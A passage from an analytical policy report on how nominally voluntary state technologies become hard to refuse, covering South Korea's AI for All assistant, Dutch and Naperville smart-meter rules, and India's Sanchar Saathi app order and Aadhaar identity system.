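The quality of the service is unproven. Bae claimed it had reached about 90% of the performance of paid foreign products, but reports of the meeting mention no test supporting the figure. He also conceded the Korean models had not quite caught up in reasoning.

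### Privacy, answers and mistakes

The main privacy dispute is over a legal change that takes effect on 9 March 2027. It will let organisations develop AI using identifiable personal data that was lawfully collected for another purpose, without asking the people concerned. Organisations will have to show that anonymised or pseudonymised data would not be enough and that the work serves a public interest, and get the commission's approval.

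Civil society groups called the change unconstitutional. Kim Hui-sun of the campaign group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy objected that the criteria for approval were unknown and that similar cases could skip review. People could not predict where their data would go, she said in The Kyunghyang Shinmun's *AI 개발 위해 동의 없이 개인정보 활용?*. The government and industry replied that strict limits would leave Korean AI behind its competitors and that the exception would include safeguards. Segye Ilbo's *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정* (2026) describes a draft decree from November that would require organisations to name a responsible person and to destroy the data once they no longer need it.

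These protections are real, but deleting a dataset does not necessarily remove what a model has learned from it. There are no reports that an AI for All operator has applied for the exception. If one did, records of people asking for help with debt or illness would be attractive training data.

The state could also influence what the assistant tells people. No reported rule for AI for All resembles Russia's test of "traditional spiritual and moral values". South Korea's main leverage is financial, since the ministry chooses the operators, lends them chips and will pay some of their bills. An operator might soften its assistant's answers about a government policy without being told to.

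A proposed law on protecting AI users would prohibit companies from distorting results for their own or a third party's benefit. This would help prevent distortion that benefits a ministry, if "third party" includes ministries. According to iNews24's *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* (2026), the proposal was still under public discussion on 30 November, and industry representatives warned that it could duplicate existing rules.

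Ordinary mistakes may do more harm than either of these. 24 Kanal reports that experts worry people would mistake an assistant's wrong benefit calculation for an official decision. In parliament, the opposition lawmaker Kim Jang-kyom raised the similar case of an elderly person who gets wrong advice about claiming the basic pension. He said the programme's name could lead people to expect compensation from the state, although parliament's research service had concluded that the state would find it difficult to compensate them directly. Bae answered that each service has an identifiable provider, even if it uses several models, and promised to make the division of responsibility clear, according to Seo and Ahn (2026) in *"모두의 AI 오류 피해 누가 배상하나"*.

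The ministry later said it would discuss having the terms of use require companies to receive and investigate complaints and handle compensation. Under such terms, the pensioner would know where to complain, but she still wouldn't know whether the pension office must accept a late claim if she missed the deadline because of the assistant. Having that claim accepted may be worth more to her than compensation from Kakao.

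### How a voluntary service could become hard to refuse

KakaoTalk will probably do more to spread the assistant than any government order could. The messenger is on 50 million phones in a country of 52 million citizens, according to The Business Times' *South Korea bets free AI can loosen ChatGPT’s grip*. Its users will not have to install anything or learn a new interface. Kakao wants 10 million monthly users for the assistant by the end of 2027. People who dislike the assistant can ignore it, but they cannot easily leave the messenger because their family, school and employer use it.

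This is still a long way from compulsion. It would become compulsory in practice if other ways of dealing with the state disappeared, as they did for Ana when the clinic and the pension office moved to the panel. India's identity system was also voluntary, but it became necessary for many services. South Korea has not announced plans to remove the alternatives. ETNews' *“등본 줘” 말 한마디면 끝* (2026) reports that the interior ministry is even building a separate voice agent for certificates, after a three-month pilot of its own AI service. But a second AI channel is little use to someone who wants to speak to an official.

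The proposed user-protection law would forbid companies from obstructing people who want to cancel. It would also require agents to confirm important actions, keep a record of them and stop immediately on request. These rules would protect people from a particular assistant, but they would not keep in-person service counters open as an alternative.

Rewards could also add pressure. Lee told the cabinet that he opposed making the service simply free, and suggested coupons and a "data dividend" for people who use it heavily. Bae floated loyalty points for sharing records of activity. A bonus for sharing is an offer as long as people who refuse lose nothing they already had. But if the service charged a fee and refunded only people who shared their records, wealthier users could pay for privacy, while poorer users would find it much harder to refuse.

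### When not sharing looks suspicious

Veld argued in June 2026 that once most people share an AI's judgement of them, not sharing it looks suspicious. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately reached a similar result in 1981 about sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. Buyers assume the worst about a seller who stays silent, so nearly every seller discloses the quality.

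Suppose an assistant that has managed people's bills for years can give each of them a signed reliability score out of 100. Five people want to rent a flat, and their scores are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. The landlord knows these five scores but not who has which. He does not require applicants to share their scores, and he assumes that anyone who doesn't has the average score of those who don't.

| Stage | Scores still hidden | What the landlord assumes about a silent applicant |
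| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody shares | 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 |
| 90 and 70 share | 50, 30, 10 | 30 |
| 50 shares | 30, 10 | 20 |
| 30 shares | 10 | 10 |

Each person who shares chooses to and benefits, but each disclosure lowers the landlord's opinion of those who don't share. Once he expects this pattern, he will also assume a score of 10 for Ana, who would have scored 80 but wants to keep her family's records in the house. A law requiring sharing to be voluntary would not help her, because nobody forced anyone to share.

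The chain breaks if some applicants have an innocent reason for staying silent. Suppose there are also five applicants who have never used the assistant but would have the same spread of scores. When the users with 90 and 70 share, the eight people still silent average 42.5, so the user with 50 shares too. The remaining seven average about 41, so the user with 30 does better by staying silent, and the process stops. Public counters and paper forms therefore protect even people who never visit them, because they keep non-users common enough that a landlord cannot assume that silence means a low score. This protection weakens as more people adopt the assistant.

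People's dislike of sharing can also stop the chain. If applicants disliked sharing as much as losing 15 points, one with a score of 30 would rather be assumed to have 20 than share. The chain also depends on proof, because applicants who could invent a score would claim 90 and the landlord would learn nothing. The most reliable remedy is probably to forbid landlords, employers and insurers to request or use such judgements, even when an applicant volunteers one.

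No report suggests that South Korea's AI for All will score its users, which would be the first step in the chain. The proposals to reward data sharing and give people copies of their logs would bring the country closer to that step. People should still be able to get their logs, because they need them to prove that the assistant harmed them. But a landlord can ask to see anything a tenant can download, which is a reason to limit what landlords may ask for.

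### The four questions

The government sponsors AI for All but does not require residents to use it. The binding conditions, including the rule on domestic models, apply to the three consortia that chose to take part.

Those consortia run the service day to day and answer to their shareholders, their customers and a ministry whose support they will need for at least the first few years. Members of parliament can question the ministry, as Kim Jang-kyom did in October, and the privacy commission can set conditions on how the companies use personal data.

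At launch, the chatbot should be able to answer questions and use a person's location. The planned agents could later obtain certificates, submit applications and make payments, but their access to government records was still undecided in mid-November. The operators can add functions as ministries connect more services, and the complete version may not be ready until late 2027.

A resident who refuses the assistant currently loses its convenience and may later miss out on a coupon. She can still use another chatbot, the government's existing website or a public office. If those offices close, or if banks and landlords begin to expect the assistant's records, she will lose much more, even though the service remains legally voluntary.

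## Smart meters: a required networked device in the home

Governments and utilities were putting networked meters into homes years before anyone planned a national AI assistant, and the resulting disputes are a useful precedent. A smart meter records a household's electricity or gas use at short intervals and sends the readings to a grid company or supplier. Many can also receive software updates, and some can cut off the supply remotely. A meter collects much less data than an assistant would, but a household needs some kind of meter to buy electricity, and some governments have tried to require a smart one.

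### What electricity readings reveal

How much the readings reveal depends largely on how often the meter takes them. A 2 kW kettle that runs for 3 minutes uses 0.1 kWh. The table shows how much this adds to the household's average power use at different intervals, assuming that for the longer intervals the whole run falls within one of them.

| Time between readings | What the kettle adds |
| --- | --- |
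| 1 second | A jump of 2 kW that lasts for 180 readings |
| 15 minutes | 0.4 kW in one reading |
| 1 hour | 0.1 kW in one reading |
| 1 day | About 0.004 kW in one reading |

The kettle is fairly easy to recognise in one-second data because power use rises sharply and falls just as sharply three minutes later. In 15-minute data, it produces the same figure as a 400-watt appliance running for the full 15 minutes.

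Software can tell appliances apart by finding such steps and comparing them with a library of known patterns, called load signatures. A fridge, for example, switches on and off all day, while a washing machine draws a lot of power to heat water and then less to turn the drum. George Hart described this approach in 1992.

It is easier to work out whether anyone is at home, because an empty house still runs a fridge but not a kettle. Several weeks of fifteen-minute readings may be enough. A small rise in electricity use at about 6:45 every weekday morning suggests breakfast, and its absence for two weeks in August suggests a holiday.

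*Smart metering and privacy in Europe* (Cuijpers and Koops, 2012) describes a draft German report from 2011 by Greveler, Justus and Löhr, which found that readings taken every few seconds or minutes could identify a coffee machine, toaster, microwave and television. An analyst could also work out which channel the television was showing by comparing its power use with the programmes on air, especially during a film of 90 minutes or more. This shows that the method could work, but not how often it would succeed in a busy home. The report's claim that four-hour readings reveal exactly when a person sleeps and cooks is hard to believe, because a single total for 4 pm to 8 pm does not show whether the person cooked at five or at seven.

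Even modest inferences can be sensitive. Cuijpers and Koops point out that readings can suggest that a family is observing Ramadan or that children are home alone. Burglars could use readings to find empty houses, and police in Xinjiang have treated unusual electricity use as a reason to investigate people. Stored readings can also reveal more as software improves, so a family cannot judge the risk only by what analysts can do when the meter is installed.

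### The Dutch dispute over compulsory meters

In 2008 the Dutch government put two bills to parliament that would have placed a smart meter in every home. Refusing the meter would have been an economic offence, punishable by a fine of up to €17,000 or up to six months in prison. The meter would have sent the grid company electricity readings every 15 minutes and gas readings every hour, and the company would have passed them to the supplier. The grid company could also have switched the supply off and on remotely, and added functions to the meter later.

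The European directive behind the bills required much less. Its main aim was to save energy, partly by giving people accurate information about their use, and it did not explicitly oblige anyone to accept a smart meter. Cuijpers and Koops call the bills' added purposes function creep, although they were in the bills before the rollout began.

*Het wetsvoorstel ‘slimme meters’* (Cuijpers and Koops, 2008) reports that the Dutch data protection authority objected in June 2008 that the legislation did not make clear who would receive which readings, and set no rules on security or on how long companies could keep the data. The minister of economic affairs then amended the proposal so that suppliers would need a customer's consent for the 15-minute and hourly readings. But suppliers would still have received daily readings, and the grid company would still have collected the detailed ones. The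 lower house passed both bills in July.

The Dutch consumers' association was not satisfied, and commissioned Cuijpers and Koops of Tilburg University to test the bills against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 protects private and family life, the home and correspondence, so it covers more than the handling of personal data. A public authority may interfere with these only if the interference is allowed by law, serves a listed aim such as public safety or economic well-being, and is "necessary in a democratic society". To meet the last condition, a government has to show that there is a pressing social need, that the benefits are in proportion to the intrusion, and that there is no less intrusive way of getting them.

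Cuijpers and Koops concluded that the bills failed on necessity. The government had not shown that people would save energy by looking up their use on a supplier's website. A display inside the home might work as well or better, without requiring any readings to leave the house. The government also had not produced enough evidence of fraud to justify a remote switch in every home.

This was a commissioned opinion, not a court ruling, and other lawyers disagreed. Rainer Knyrim and Gerald Trieb argued in 2011 that smart metering makes economic sense only if the vast majority of homes take part, so a legal duty might be the safest basis. Cuijpers and Koops answered that economic arguments do not always outweigh privacy, and that a government must prove its case for the particular meter it wants. The Dutch government had not done so. According to a senator's speech published by the Dutch Senate,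 the minister herself regarded the expected energy saving of 2% as "not firm".

On 7 April 2009 the Senate refused to accept the bills unless the minister changed them. The compulsory rollout and the threat of prison alarmed senators most. *Dutch Senate blocks mandatory meters* (van Staden ten Brink, 2009) reports that some also feared hackers could intercept the data. The Senate cannot amend a bill, but it can threaten to reject one, and the government responded with two amending bills. Before most homes had the meters, the consumers' association and the senators had used what Hirschman called voice.

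The law that parliament completed in February 2011 gave each household four choices:

- It could keep its old meter.
- It could have a smart meter but ask the grid company to stop reading it, which the company had to do.
- It could accept a standard set of readings, for annual bills, changes of address or supplier, two-monthly usage summaries and technical management.
- It could consent to more detailed readings, and withdraw that consent later.

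Privacy First, a Dutch campaign group, published a criticism in which Jaap-Henk Hoepman of Radboud University called for opt-in instead of opt-out. The difference matters because many people never change a default.

### What Dutch law allows in 2026

The right to keep an old meter lasted about fifteen years. A new Energy Act took effect on 1 January 2026, and a decree in the Staatsblad (2025) repealed the old electricity and gas laws that day. Every small connection must now have either a smart meter or a "digital" one, which does not send readings. If a household was offered one of these meters but has not had it installed, the grid company must give the household's personal data to a government inspectorate for enforcement, according to the Staatscourant's *Nader Rapport* (2025).

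In February 2026 the climate minister, Sophie Hermans, said in a written answer published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2026) that people can no longer refuse to have an old analogue meter replaced. They can still ask the grid company to switch off a smart meter's communication, or choose the digital meter, but in both cases they have to send in their own readings.

The grid companies' association, Netbeheer Nederland (2025), says a meter must separately measure the electricity a home takes from the grid and the electricity it feeds back. This is a good reason to replace an old meter in a home with solar panels, but a weaker reason in a home that feeds nothing back.

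Even so, the new duty is much narrower than the one in the 2008 bills. A household must accept the device but doesn't have to let it transmit. The digital meter protects privacy better than a smart meter with its communication switched off, because with a smart meter residents have to trust the grid company to leave it off.

Grid companies also publish a list of approved uses for the readings they collect. Netbeheer Nederland's *Goedgekeurde use cases* (2025) includes finding voltage problems and compensating customers after power cuts of more than four hours. A public list gives residents something specific to object to if a company wants to add another use.

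### Naperville: when a meter reading is a search

Naperville, Illinois, owns its electricity utility and received an $11 million federal grant to modernise the grid. Its smart meters take readings every 15 minutes, and the city keeps the data for up to three years. Residents cannot opt out. They can ask for a meter with its wireless transmitter disabled, but it records the same data, which staff collect by hand. A citizens' group sued in 2011, but the city began installing the meters in 2012, according to Utility Dive.

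The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), three Seventh Circuit appeal judges held that collecting smart-meter readings was a search but a reasonable one.

For the first part they relied on *Kyllo v. United States*, a 2001 Supreme Court case. Police had pointed a thermal imager at a house, found that part of it was unusually hot, and inferred that the occupant was growing marijuana under lamps. The Court held that the government conducts a search when it uses a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that it could otherwise have learned only by entering.

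The Seventh Circuit reasoned that meter data was at least as revealing as the crude heat image in *Kyllo*. With readings collected over time, police could identify grow lights more confidently than with a thermal imager, and could check many homes over many years. Officials would have to draw inferences from the readings, but *Kyllo* had already rejected that defence.

Naperville also argued that residents had shared the data voluntarily by buying electricity. American courts often give less protection to information that people knowingly hand to a third party. The judges replied that there was no third party, because the city's own utility collected the readings. They added that "a choice to share data imposed by fiat is no choice at all". The same reasoning could help people who use a state assistant only because they cannot get a clinic appointment without it.

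The judges then weighed the intrusion against the benefits. Utility staff collected the data without entering homes or aiming to prosecute anyone. The city's rules required a warrant or court order before the utility could give customer data to the police. The benefits were that the meters could help the utility restore power faster, charge less outside peak hours and make fewer home visits. The judges warned that they might decide differently if a city took readings more often, or if police or other officials could obtain them more easily.

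A household assistant with a microphone would probably be harder to justify under this test, because it could collect speech continuously. But the judgment offers less protection than it may seem to. The case ended before trial, so the judges assumed the residents' claims about the data were true without testing them. The city also wrote the warrant rule itself, and if it relaxed the rule, residents might have to go back to court.

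The legal scholar Kerr (2018), in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes*, noted that the readings count as a search at least until smart meters come into "general public use". A government could then weaken the constitutional protection against a device by putting it in every home. One answer is that the exception for general public use concerns technology that members of the public routinely use themselves, and people would not be reading their neighbours' electricity use even if every house had a smart meter. The judges did not settle the point because they thought too few utilities had adopted the meters for the exception to apply.

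### Who controls the off switch?

A meter that can cut off the power creates a different danger. Energy companies wanted the switch mainly for customers who do not pay. A supplier can use it to move a customer to prepayment without a court order or a home visit, and the power then stops when the credit runs out. *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, warned that Britain planned to replace 47 million meters with ones of this kind.

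*Who controls the off switch?* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2010) describes a hypothetical attacker who takes over the central system that controls a country's meters, commands every meter to cut the supply, then changes the cryptographic keys so that the companies cannot restore it. Electricians would have to bypass the meters by hand, and some homes would have no power for weeks. A faulty software update could have much the same effect.

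Anderson and Fuloria also saw a political risk. The British government planned to route all meter communications through its own central system, which would have let it cut power to individual households. A government could use this to share out shortages more fairly than by cutting off whole streets. It could also cut off families that missed an energy-saving target, although Anderson and Fuloria said there was no immediate threat of this.

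Their proposed remedies would make the switch harder to misuse:

- A meter would warn the customer of a move to prepayment and wait about fourteen days, so that people would notice an attack before it took effect.
- A company would need a second company, or the regulator, to agree before it could take over another company's meters.
- The regulator's equipment would normally allow only a few thousand such takeovers a day.
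- The manufacturer would have a backup key in a vault, for use if someone stole the main one.
- In a shortage, the company would raise the price for customers on special tariffs and leave their supply on.

Some of these remedies conflict. If an attacker had switched off four million meters and another company had to take them over to restore power, a limit of 5,000 meters a day would mean recovery took 800 days. Someone would need the authority to lift the limit in an emergency, and an attacker would try to obtain that authority.

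By 2010 regulators in Britain and the United States had begun to recognise the problem, according to Anderson and Fuloria. The Dutch government is addressing it in its next generation of meters by dividing the device into separate parts. The grid companies expect to buy about 7.9 million measuring modules, 60% of them from the Chinese company Kaifa and the rest from a French company. When members of parliament objected, Hermans replied that the module contains no switch and that nobody can turn it off remotely. According to the Tweede Kamer, the meter's communications and encryption do not run through the module either.

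This should prevent the module's supplier from cutting off homes, but the assurance covers only one component of the meter. The audit reports are also confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check the claim. Anderson and Fuloria had recommended publishing both the design and the test plan so that independent experts could look for mistakes. Dutch law separately requires suppliers to take steps to avoid disconnecting people who fall behind on their bills, where possible.

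### Opt-out fees as a price on exit

Some American utilities let customers decline a smart meter but charge them a fee, usually to cover the cost of sending someone to read the old one. This fee can rise even if nobody wants to punish refusal. Suppose a meter reader costs $300 a day and can visit 200 neighbouring homes, which works out to $1.50 a home. Once most of those homes have smart meters, the reader may have to drive between the rest and manage only 20 a day, which raises the cost to $15 a home.

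Before the change, everyone shared the cost of meter readings, and a household that wanted privacy paid nothing extra. The utility can defend the $15 fee as a real cost, but on Pettit's account, keeping the old meter for a fee is a different option from keeping it for free. A fee is also hardest on poorer families. The Dutch rule is cheaper for households, since they spend a few minutes sending in their own readings instead of paying a fee.

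Opting out of a networked meter can cost a household money even when there is no opt-out fee. Draft Dutch rules would make network charges depend on the time of day, but only for households whose meter transmits data. Other households would pay according to their total use. CE Delft (2026), a Dutch research firm, found in surveys on time-based charges that at most 15% of consumers would consider switching off their meter's data transmission.

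Suppose the network charge is 15 cents per kWh at peak times and 5 cents at other times, and households without a communicating meter pay a flat 10 cents. A family that uses 70% of its electricity at peak times would pay an average of 12 cents under the time-based charge, so it saves money by switching off the meter's communication link. If most of the households that switch off are like this one, the flat charge no longer covers their costs, and the grid company has a reason to ask for 12 cents. Ana uses only 30% of her electricity at peak times, so she would pay an average of 8 cents under the time-based charge but must now pay 12 to keep her readings private. At 2,500 kWh a year, the difference is €100.

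A regulator could prevent this by limiting the gap between the two charges, but other customers would then pay part of the cost. Another Dutch proposal would require a communicating meter for anyone who shares energy with other households or earns money by changing when they use it. This requirement is easier to justify because such schemes depend on detailed readings, and people who don't join them keep their ordinary supply.

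### The four questions

Dutch law now requires every household with a small connection to have a smart or digital meter. The city of Naperville requires a smart meter in every home that its utility supplies.

Regional grid companies run the Dutch meters under a law that limits what they may collect, and the minister can order them to improve security. Naperville's utility belongs to the city, so residents can complain to officials they elect. Those officials also write the rules on who may see the data.

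Smart meters measure energy use, and an analyst may be able to tell from the data when people are at home and sometimes what they are doing. Some meters also have a switch that can cut off the supply. Remote updates can change what the software in many meters does, although engineers can keep the measuring part sealed and leave out the switch.

A Dutch household that refuses to let its meter transmit data has to send in its own readings, and may later pay a higher network charge. If it refuses to have any approved meter at all, the grid company reports it to the inspectorate. Naperville residents have less choice, because only the city's utility can sell them electricity.

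## India: an app order withdrawn and an identity system that became necessary

Between December 2025 and April 2026 the Indian government gave up two plans to put its own apps on every new phone. The first, for a security app called Sanchar Saathi, lasted less than a week. Over the previous fifteen years the government had built Aadhaar, a biometric identity system that officials described as voluntary but that many people now need for food rations, pensions and banking.

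### The order of 28 November 2025

On 28 November 2025 the telecommunications department ordered every company that makes or imports phones for India to preinstall Sanchar Saathi, whose name means "communication partner". It sent the order confidentially, and Reuters revealed it on Monday 1 December. That evening the government confirmed the main terms in a press release, the Ministry of Communications' *DoT issues directions for pre-installation of Sanchar Saathi App* (2025):

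- Companies had 90 days to comply and 120 days to report that they had done so.
- Buyers had to be able to see and open the app when they first set up the phone.
- Companies had to ensure that the app's functions were "not disabled or restricted".
- For phones already on their way to shops, companies had to try to add the app through a software update.

The order's stated purpose was to fight phone theft and fraud. Every handset has an identifying number, the IMEI, which networks use to block stolen phones. Criminals copy a legitimate IMEI onto other handsets, so the same number appears in several places at once and the authorities cannot easily tell which phone to block. Second-hand phones may also be stolen. The Sanchar Saathi app lets users check a phone's IMEI, report suspected fraud, block a lost phone and see which mobile connections exist in their name. Maruccia's *India orders mandatory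 security app on phones, Apple refuses to comply* reports that, according to the authorities, the app has helped recover more than 700,000 phones since January 2025.

These functions are useful, but they don't obviously require an app on every phone. The department already offered the same checks on a website, and someone buying a second-hand phone needs to check it before paying.

### Could owners delete the app?

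As with Russia's draft rules for Alice AI, there was a dispute over whether users could delete the app. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi, concluded from clause 7(b) of the order, which contained the words about disabling and restricting, that users could not meaningfully refuse or remove it, according to DT Next's *Directive says Sanchar Saathi app shouldn’t be disabled or restricted*. But the communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, called the app "completely optional" and said that anyone could delete it, according to Telco Magazine's *India’s Sanchar Saathi Mandate Reshapes Device Policy*.

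Scindia later said that people had misconstrued the clause, according to Business Today's *Govt decides to remove clause making pre-installation of the app mandatory* (2025). He had a point, because the clause was addressed to manufacturers and may have meant only that a company such as Samsung must not ship the app with half its functions switched off. But the published terms did not mention a right to delete the app. A manufacturer that had to prove its compliance within four months would have been safer making the app impossible to delete than relying on a minister's remark.

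Scindia also told Parliament that the app could not conduct surveillance and stayed inactive until the user registered (Nagpal, 2025, *Govt backtracks on Sanchar Saathi app mandatory pre-installation decision following uproar*). Even if that was true, his assurance applied only to the version available that week.

### Five days from order to withdrawal

Apple did not plan to comply. *Apple to resist India order to preload state-run app* (Kalra and Vengattil, 2025) cites industry sources who said the company would tell the government privately that it follows no such mandates anywhere, because they create security and privacy problems. It did not intend to go to court. Samsung and others were reviewing the order, which the government had issued without consulting the industry. *India revokes order to preload smartphones with state-owned security app* (Ellis-Petersen, 2025) reports that Google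 also made clear it would not comply. The opposition Congress party demanded that the government withdraw the order.

The government withdrew the order on the afternoon of 3 December, five days after issuing it and two days after the public learned of it. The Ministry of Communications' *Government removes mandatory pre-installation of Sanchar Saathi App* (2025) attributes the withdrawal to the app's success. About 14 million people had downloaded it, and 600,000 had registered to do so in the previous day, ten times the usual rate. The ministry said the mandate had been meant to speed up adoption and was no longer needed.

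This is hard to accept as the main reason. Fourteen million is about 2% of India's 730 million smartphones, and the surge came while the app was widely covered in the news. Bloomberg Government's *India Scraps Phone Security App Order After Public Backlash* (2025) attributes the decision to public and opposition concerns about privacy and surveillance.

On 2 December, the day before the withdrawal, a lawyer asked for a copy of the directions under India's freedom of information law. On 27 December the Department of Telecommunications (2025) refused, citing an exemption for information that could endanger someone's safety or expose a confidential source. It added that preinstallation was no longer mandatory. Journalists had already quoted parts of the order, so the danger in releasing the full text is hard to see.

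A companion order stayed in place after the app order was withdrawn. The Department of Telecommunications (2025) announced that, under this order, a messaging app must stop working unless the phone contains the SIM card with which the user registered, and its web version must log users out at least every six hours. The Morning Standard's *WIDER CONSULTATION NEEDED TO AVOID TECH POLICY U-TURNS* (2025) noted that this would affect travellers who rely on wifi while abroad. The companion order attached a condition to a service that people already used, rather than putting a government app on their phones. Aadhaar also spread through conditions on existing services.

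### The next request, in 2026

In January 2026 the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), the state body that runs Aadhaar, asked the IT ministry to approach Apple, Google and other companies about preinstalling the Aadhaar app. Republic World's *Aadhaar App Preloaded on Every Phone?* (2026) describes the industry's opposition, which became public in March. On 17 April UIDAI said the ministry had consulted the electronics industry and did not favour a mandate.

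*India drops proposal to mandate national ID app Aadhaar on smartphones* (Vengattil, Kalra and Acharya, 2026) reports that the proposal was the government's sixth attempt in two years to have a state app preinstalled on phones, and that the industry had opposed every one. Another of the six was for Sachet, which sends disaster alerts. Manufacturers said they would need separate production lines for Indian and export phones, which would raise costs. A senior official told Reuters that the IT ministry would not support preloading any app "unless it is considered very essential", an exception that leaves the government able to try again.

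### How Aadhaar became necessary

The government created the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) in 2009 and began issuing twelve-digit Aadhaar numbers the next year. Each number is linked to a central record of a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. To authenticate someone, a shop or office sends the number and a fresh scan to UIDAI, whose servers compare the scan with the record and return yes or no. Nearly 1.34 billion residents now have a number.

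Officials at first presented enrolment in Aadhaar as a choice, and the Supreme Court tried to keep it one. In a 2013 interim order, the court said nobody should suffer for lacking an Aadhaar number. In August 2015 it limited Aadhaar to subsidised food, kerosene and cooking gas while the legal challenges continued. Legally India's *Consti bench surprises all, modifies Aadhaar interim order* (2015) recounts how the court relaxed the limit two months later, after the government and others asked it to exempt more schemes. The court added schemes including pensions and the rural jobs programme, but still described Aadhaar as voluntary.

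About a billion people had enrolled in Aadhaar by the time Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in March 2016. Section 7 lets the government require Aadhaar for benefits paid for from central funds. Departments then added requirements one at a time. SFLC.in's *Hearing Update* (2017) describes a challenge to notifications requiring Aadhaar for seventeen welfare schemes, including school meals and scholarships for disabled students. Legally India's *Overview of the Legal Issues around Aadhaar* reports that in June 2017 the Supreme Court upheld, with some qualifications, a rule requiring Aadhaar to file tax returns. The government also told people to link their bank accounts and mobile numbers to Aadhaar.

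Each step looked modest because so many people already had an Aadhaar number. An official who made Aadhaar a condition of a scholarship in 2017 could reasonably say that most applicants would only have to write down twelve digits. But every new condition made life harder for people who had no number or whose fingerprints the scanner could not read.

### The 2018 judgment

In August 2017 nine Supreme Court judges held that privacy is a fundamental right, which the state may limit only with a clear basis in law, for a legitimate aim, and in proportion to that aim. (Bar and Bench's *The inverted republic* argues that the Sanchar Saathi order would have failed this test because it rested on an administrative direction, but no court had to decide the question.) On 26 September 2018 five judges applied this right to Aadhaar in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* and upheld most of the Aadhaar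 Act by four votes to one.

| Use of Aadhaar | What the majority decided |
| --- | --- |
| Benefits paid for from central funds | The government may require it |
| Tax returns | The government may require it |
| Bank accounts | Struck down the requirement |
| Mobile numbers | Struck down the requirement |
| School admission | Schools may not require it |
| Identity checks by private companies under a contract | Struck down the provision allowing them |

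The majority also held that the government must not deny a child a benefit for lack of a number, and that UIDAI could keep authentication records for no more than six months, instead of five years. They accepted that authentication sometimes fails, but thought the system should be repaired rather than ended.

Justice D.Y. Chandrachud would have struck down the whole Act, first because the government had passed it as a money bill, a type of bill on taxes and spending that the upper house cannot block. He called this a fraud on the Constitution. He also thought the government had not shown that less intrusive ways of identifying people would fail. Anyone who could link records through a single number could build a profile of a person's life. He also objected to making someone's food depend on a successful biometric match, because such matching is a matter of probability.

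Because the majority let the government require Aadhaar for public benefits but not for private services, exit became easiest for people who depended least on the state. A salaried worker won the right to a phone and a bank account without Aadhaar, although she still needed it for her taxes. A widow living on rations and a pension gained much less, because the government could still require Aadhaar for the benefits she could not do without.

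### The legal position in 2026

Parliament amended the Act in 2019 so that banks and phone companies could accept Aadhaar from customers who chose to use it. In 2021 the Supreme Court declined to reopen its 2018 judgment, and Chandrachud again dissented. The 2018 compromise therefore still largely governs the system, and most of the debate is now about exceptions.

A notification of 14 October 2026 illustrates how the exceptions work. It requires Aadhaar for a scholarship under PM CARES for Children, a scheme that helps children stay in school. According to PTI's *Centre Makes Aadhaar Authentication Mandatory For PM CARES For Children Scheme* (2026), officials must not refuse the scholarship to a child who has no number or whose authentication fails. They must check other documents and, where possible, offer another biometric method or a one-time code. But a child without a number must still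 apply for one, with a parent's or guardian's consent, and the usual substitute proof includes a slip showing that the child has applied. A family can therefore get the scholarship without Aadhaar for now, but the rules do not provide for staying out of the system permanently.

In November 2026 the Supreme Court heard that many blind and low-vision people could not complete Aadhaar's face authentication alone, despite the court's earlier directions. The court had described Aadhaar as voluntary in 2015. The New Indian Express's *SC warns Centre, UIDAI of contempt over lack of accessible Aadhaar authentication* reports that the court now called authentication essential for welfare benefits, pensions, rations and banking, and threatened the government and UIDAI with contempt proceedings.

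In another case, the Supreme Court in June asked the central and state governments to respond to a petition seeking to stop officials from accepting Aadhaar as proof of citizenship, address or date of birth, according to Shrivastava (2026), in *Supreme Court Seeks Centre, States' Response On Plea Against Using Aadhaar Card*.

The government may also replace the number without reducing people's dependence on it. In November a minister, Rajiv Ranjan Singh, said that biometrics and voter ID numbers would soon replace Aadhaar in welfare payments, because anyone could now get an Aadhaar card in five minutes. One minister's speech is not yet a policy, and Sharma's *Biometrics, voter IDs for beneficiary payments, not Aadhaar* points out that he did not name the schemes. Opposition parties objected that the Election Commission was revising the electoral rolls at the time. Mint's *Voter ID to replace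 Aadhaar for welfare payments?* quotes a Congress politician's claim that the revision had removed at least 133 million people. Under Singh's plan, someone wrongly struck off the roll could lose both her vote and her pension. *Civil society group urges Centre to delink welfare benefits from voter roll* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the group asked for a public assurance that this would not happen.

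### What fingerprint checks did to food rations in Jharkhand

The best evidence on what compulsory authentication does to people comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. India's Public Distribution System sells subsidised grain to about 800 million people through licensed dealers. Some of the grain never reaches customers, a loss economists call leakage. The state government hoped that dealers would steal less if each customer had to prove her identity with a fingerprint.

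Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, tested this by randomising which areas introduced the checks first. Of 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries, 87 introduced them first, and the other 45 served as a comparison until May 2017. The researchers compared the grain the government issued to dealers with the grain nearly 4,000 sampled households said they received.

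The checks alone did not reduce leakage. The average household received about as much grain as before but spent slightly more time and money getting it. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand received about 10% less.

The checks failed partly because they addressed a minor problem. In the comparison areas, leakage was around 20%, but at most 3% of ration cards were fake. Dealers often gave real customers less grain than they recorded, for example by recording 20 kg and handing over 18, and a fingerprint check can't detect this because it only confirms the customer's identity.

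In July 2017 the state began using the new digital records to decide how much grain each dealer should get, a reform called reconciliation. Suppose a dealer receives 1,000 kg a month for 50 households, and five of them fail to authenticate. Under the old system he received another 1,000 kg the next month, so he could give the five families their 100 kg anyway or sell it. Under reconciliation he receives only 900 kg, because the records show 100 kg left in his shop. This makes stealing harder, but a dealer who gives grain to a widow whose worn fingerprints fail to scan must now pay for it himself.

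The state made matters worse by counting stock from previous months. On paper, the average dealer in the areas that went first had a full month's grain left over, but many dealers had already disposed of theirs. Some told customers they had nothing to give them. In the first month, 1.6 million more people in those areas received no rations. The state abandoned the policy within four months, but tried again in August 2018.

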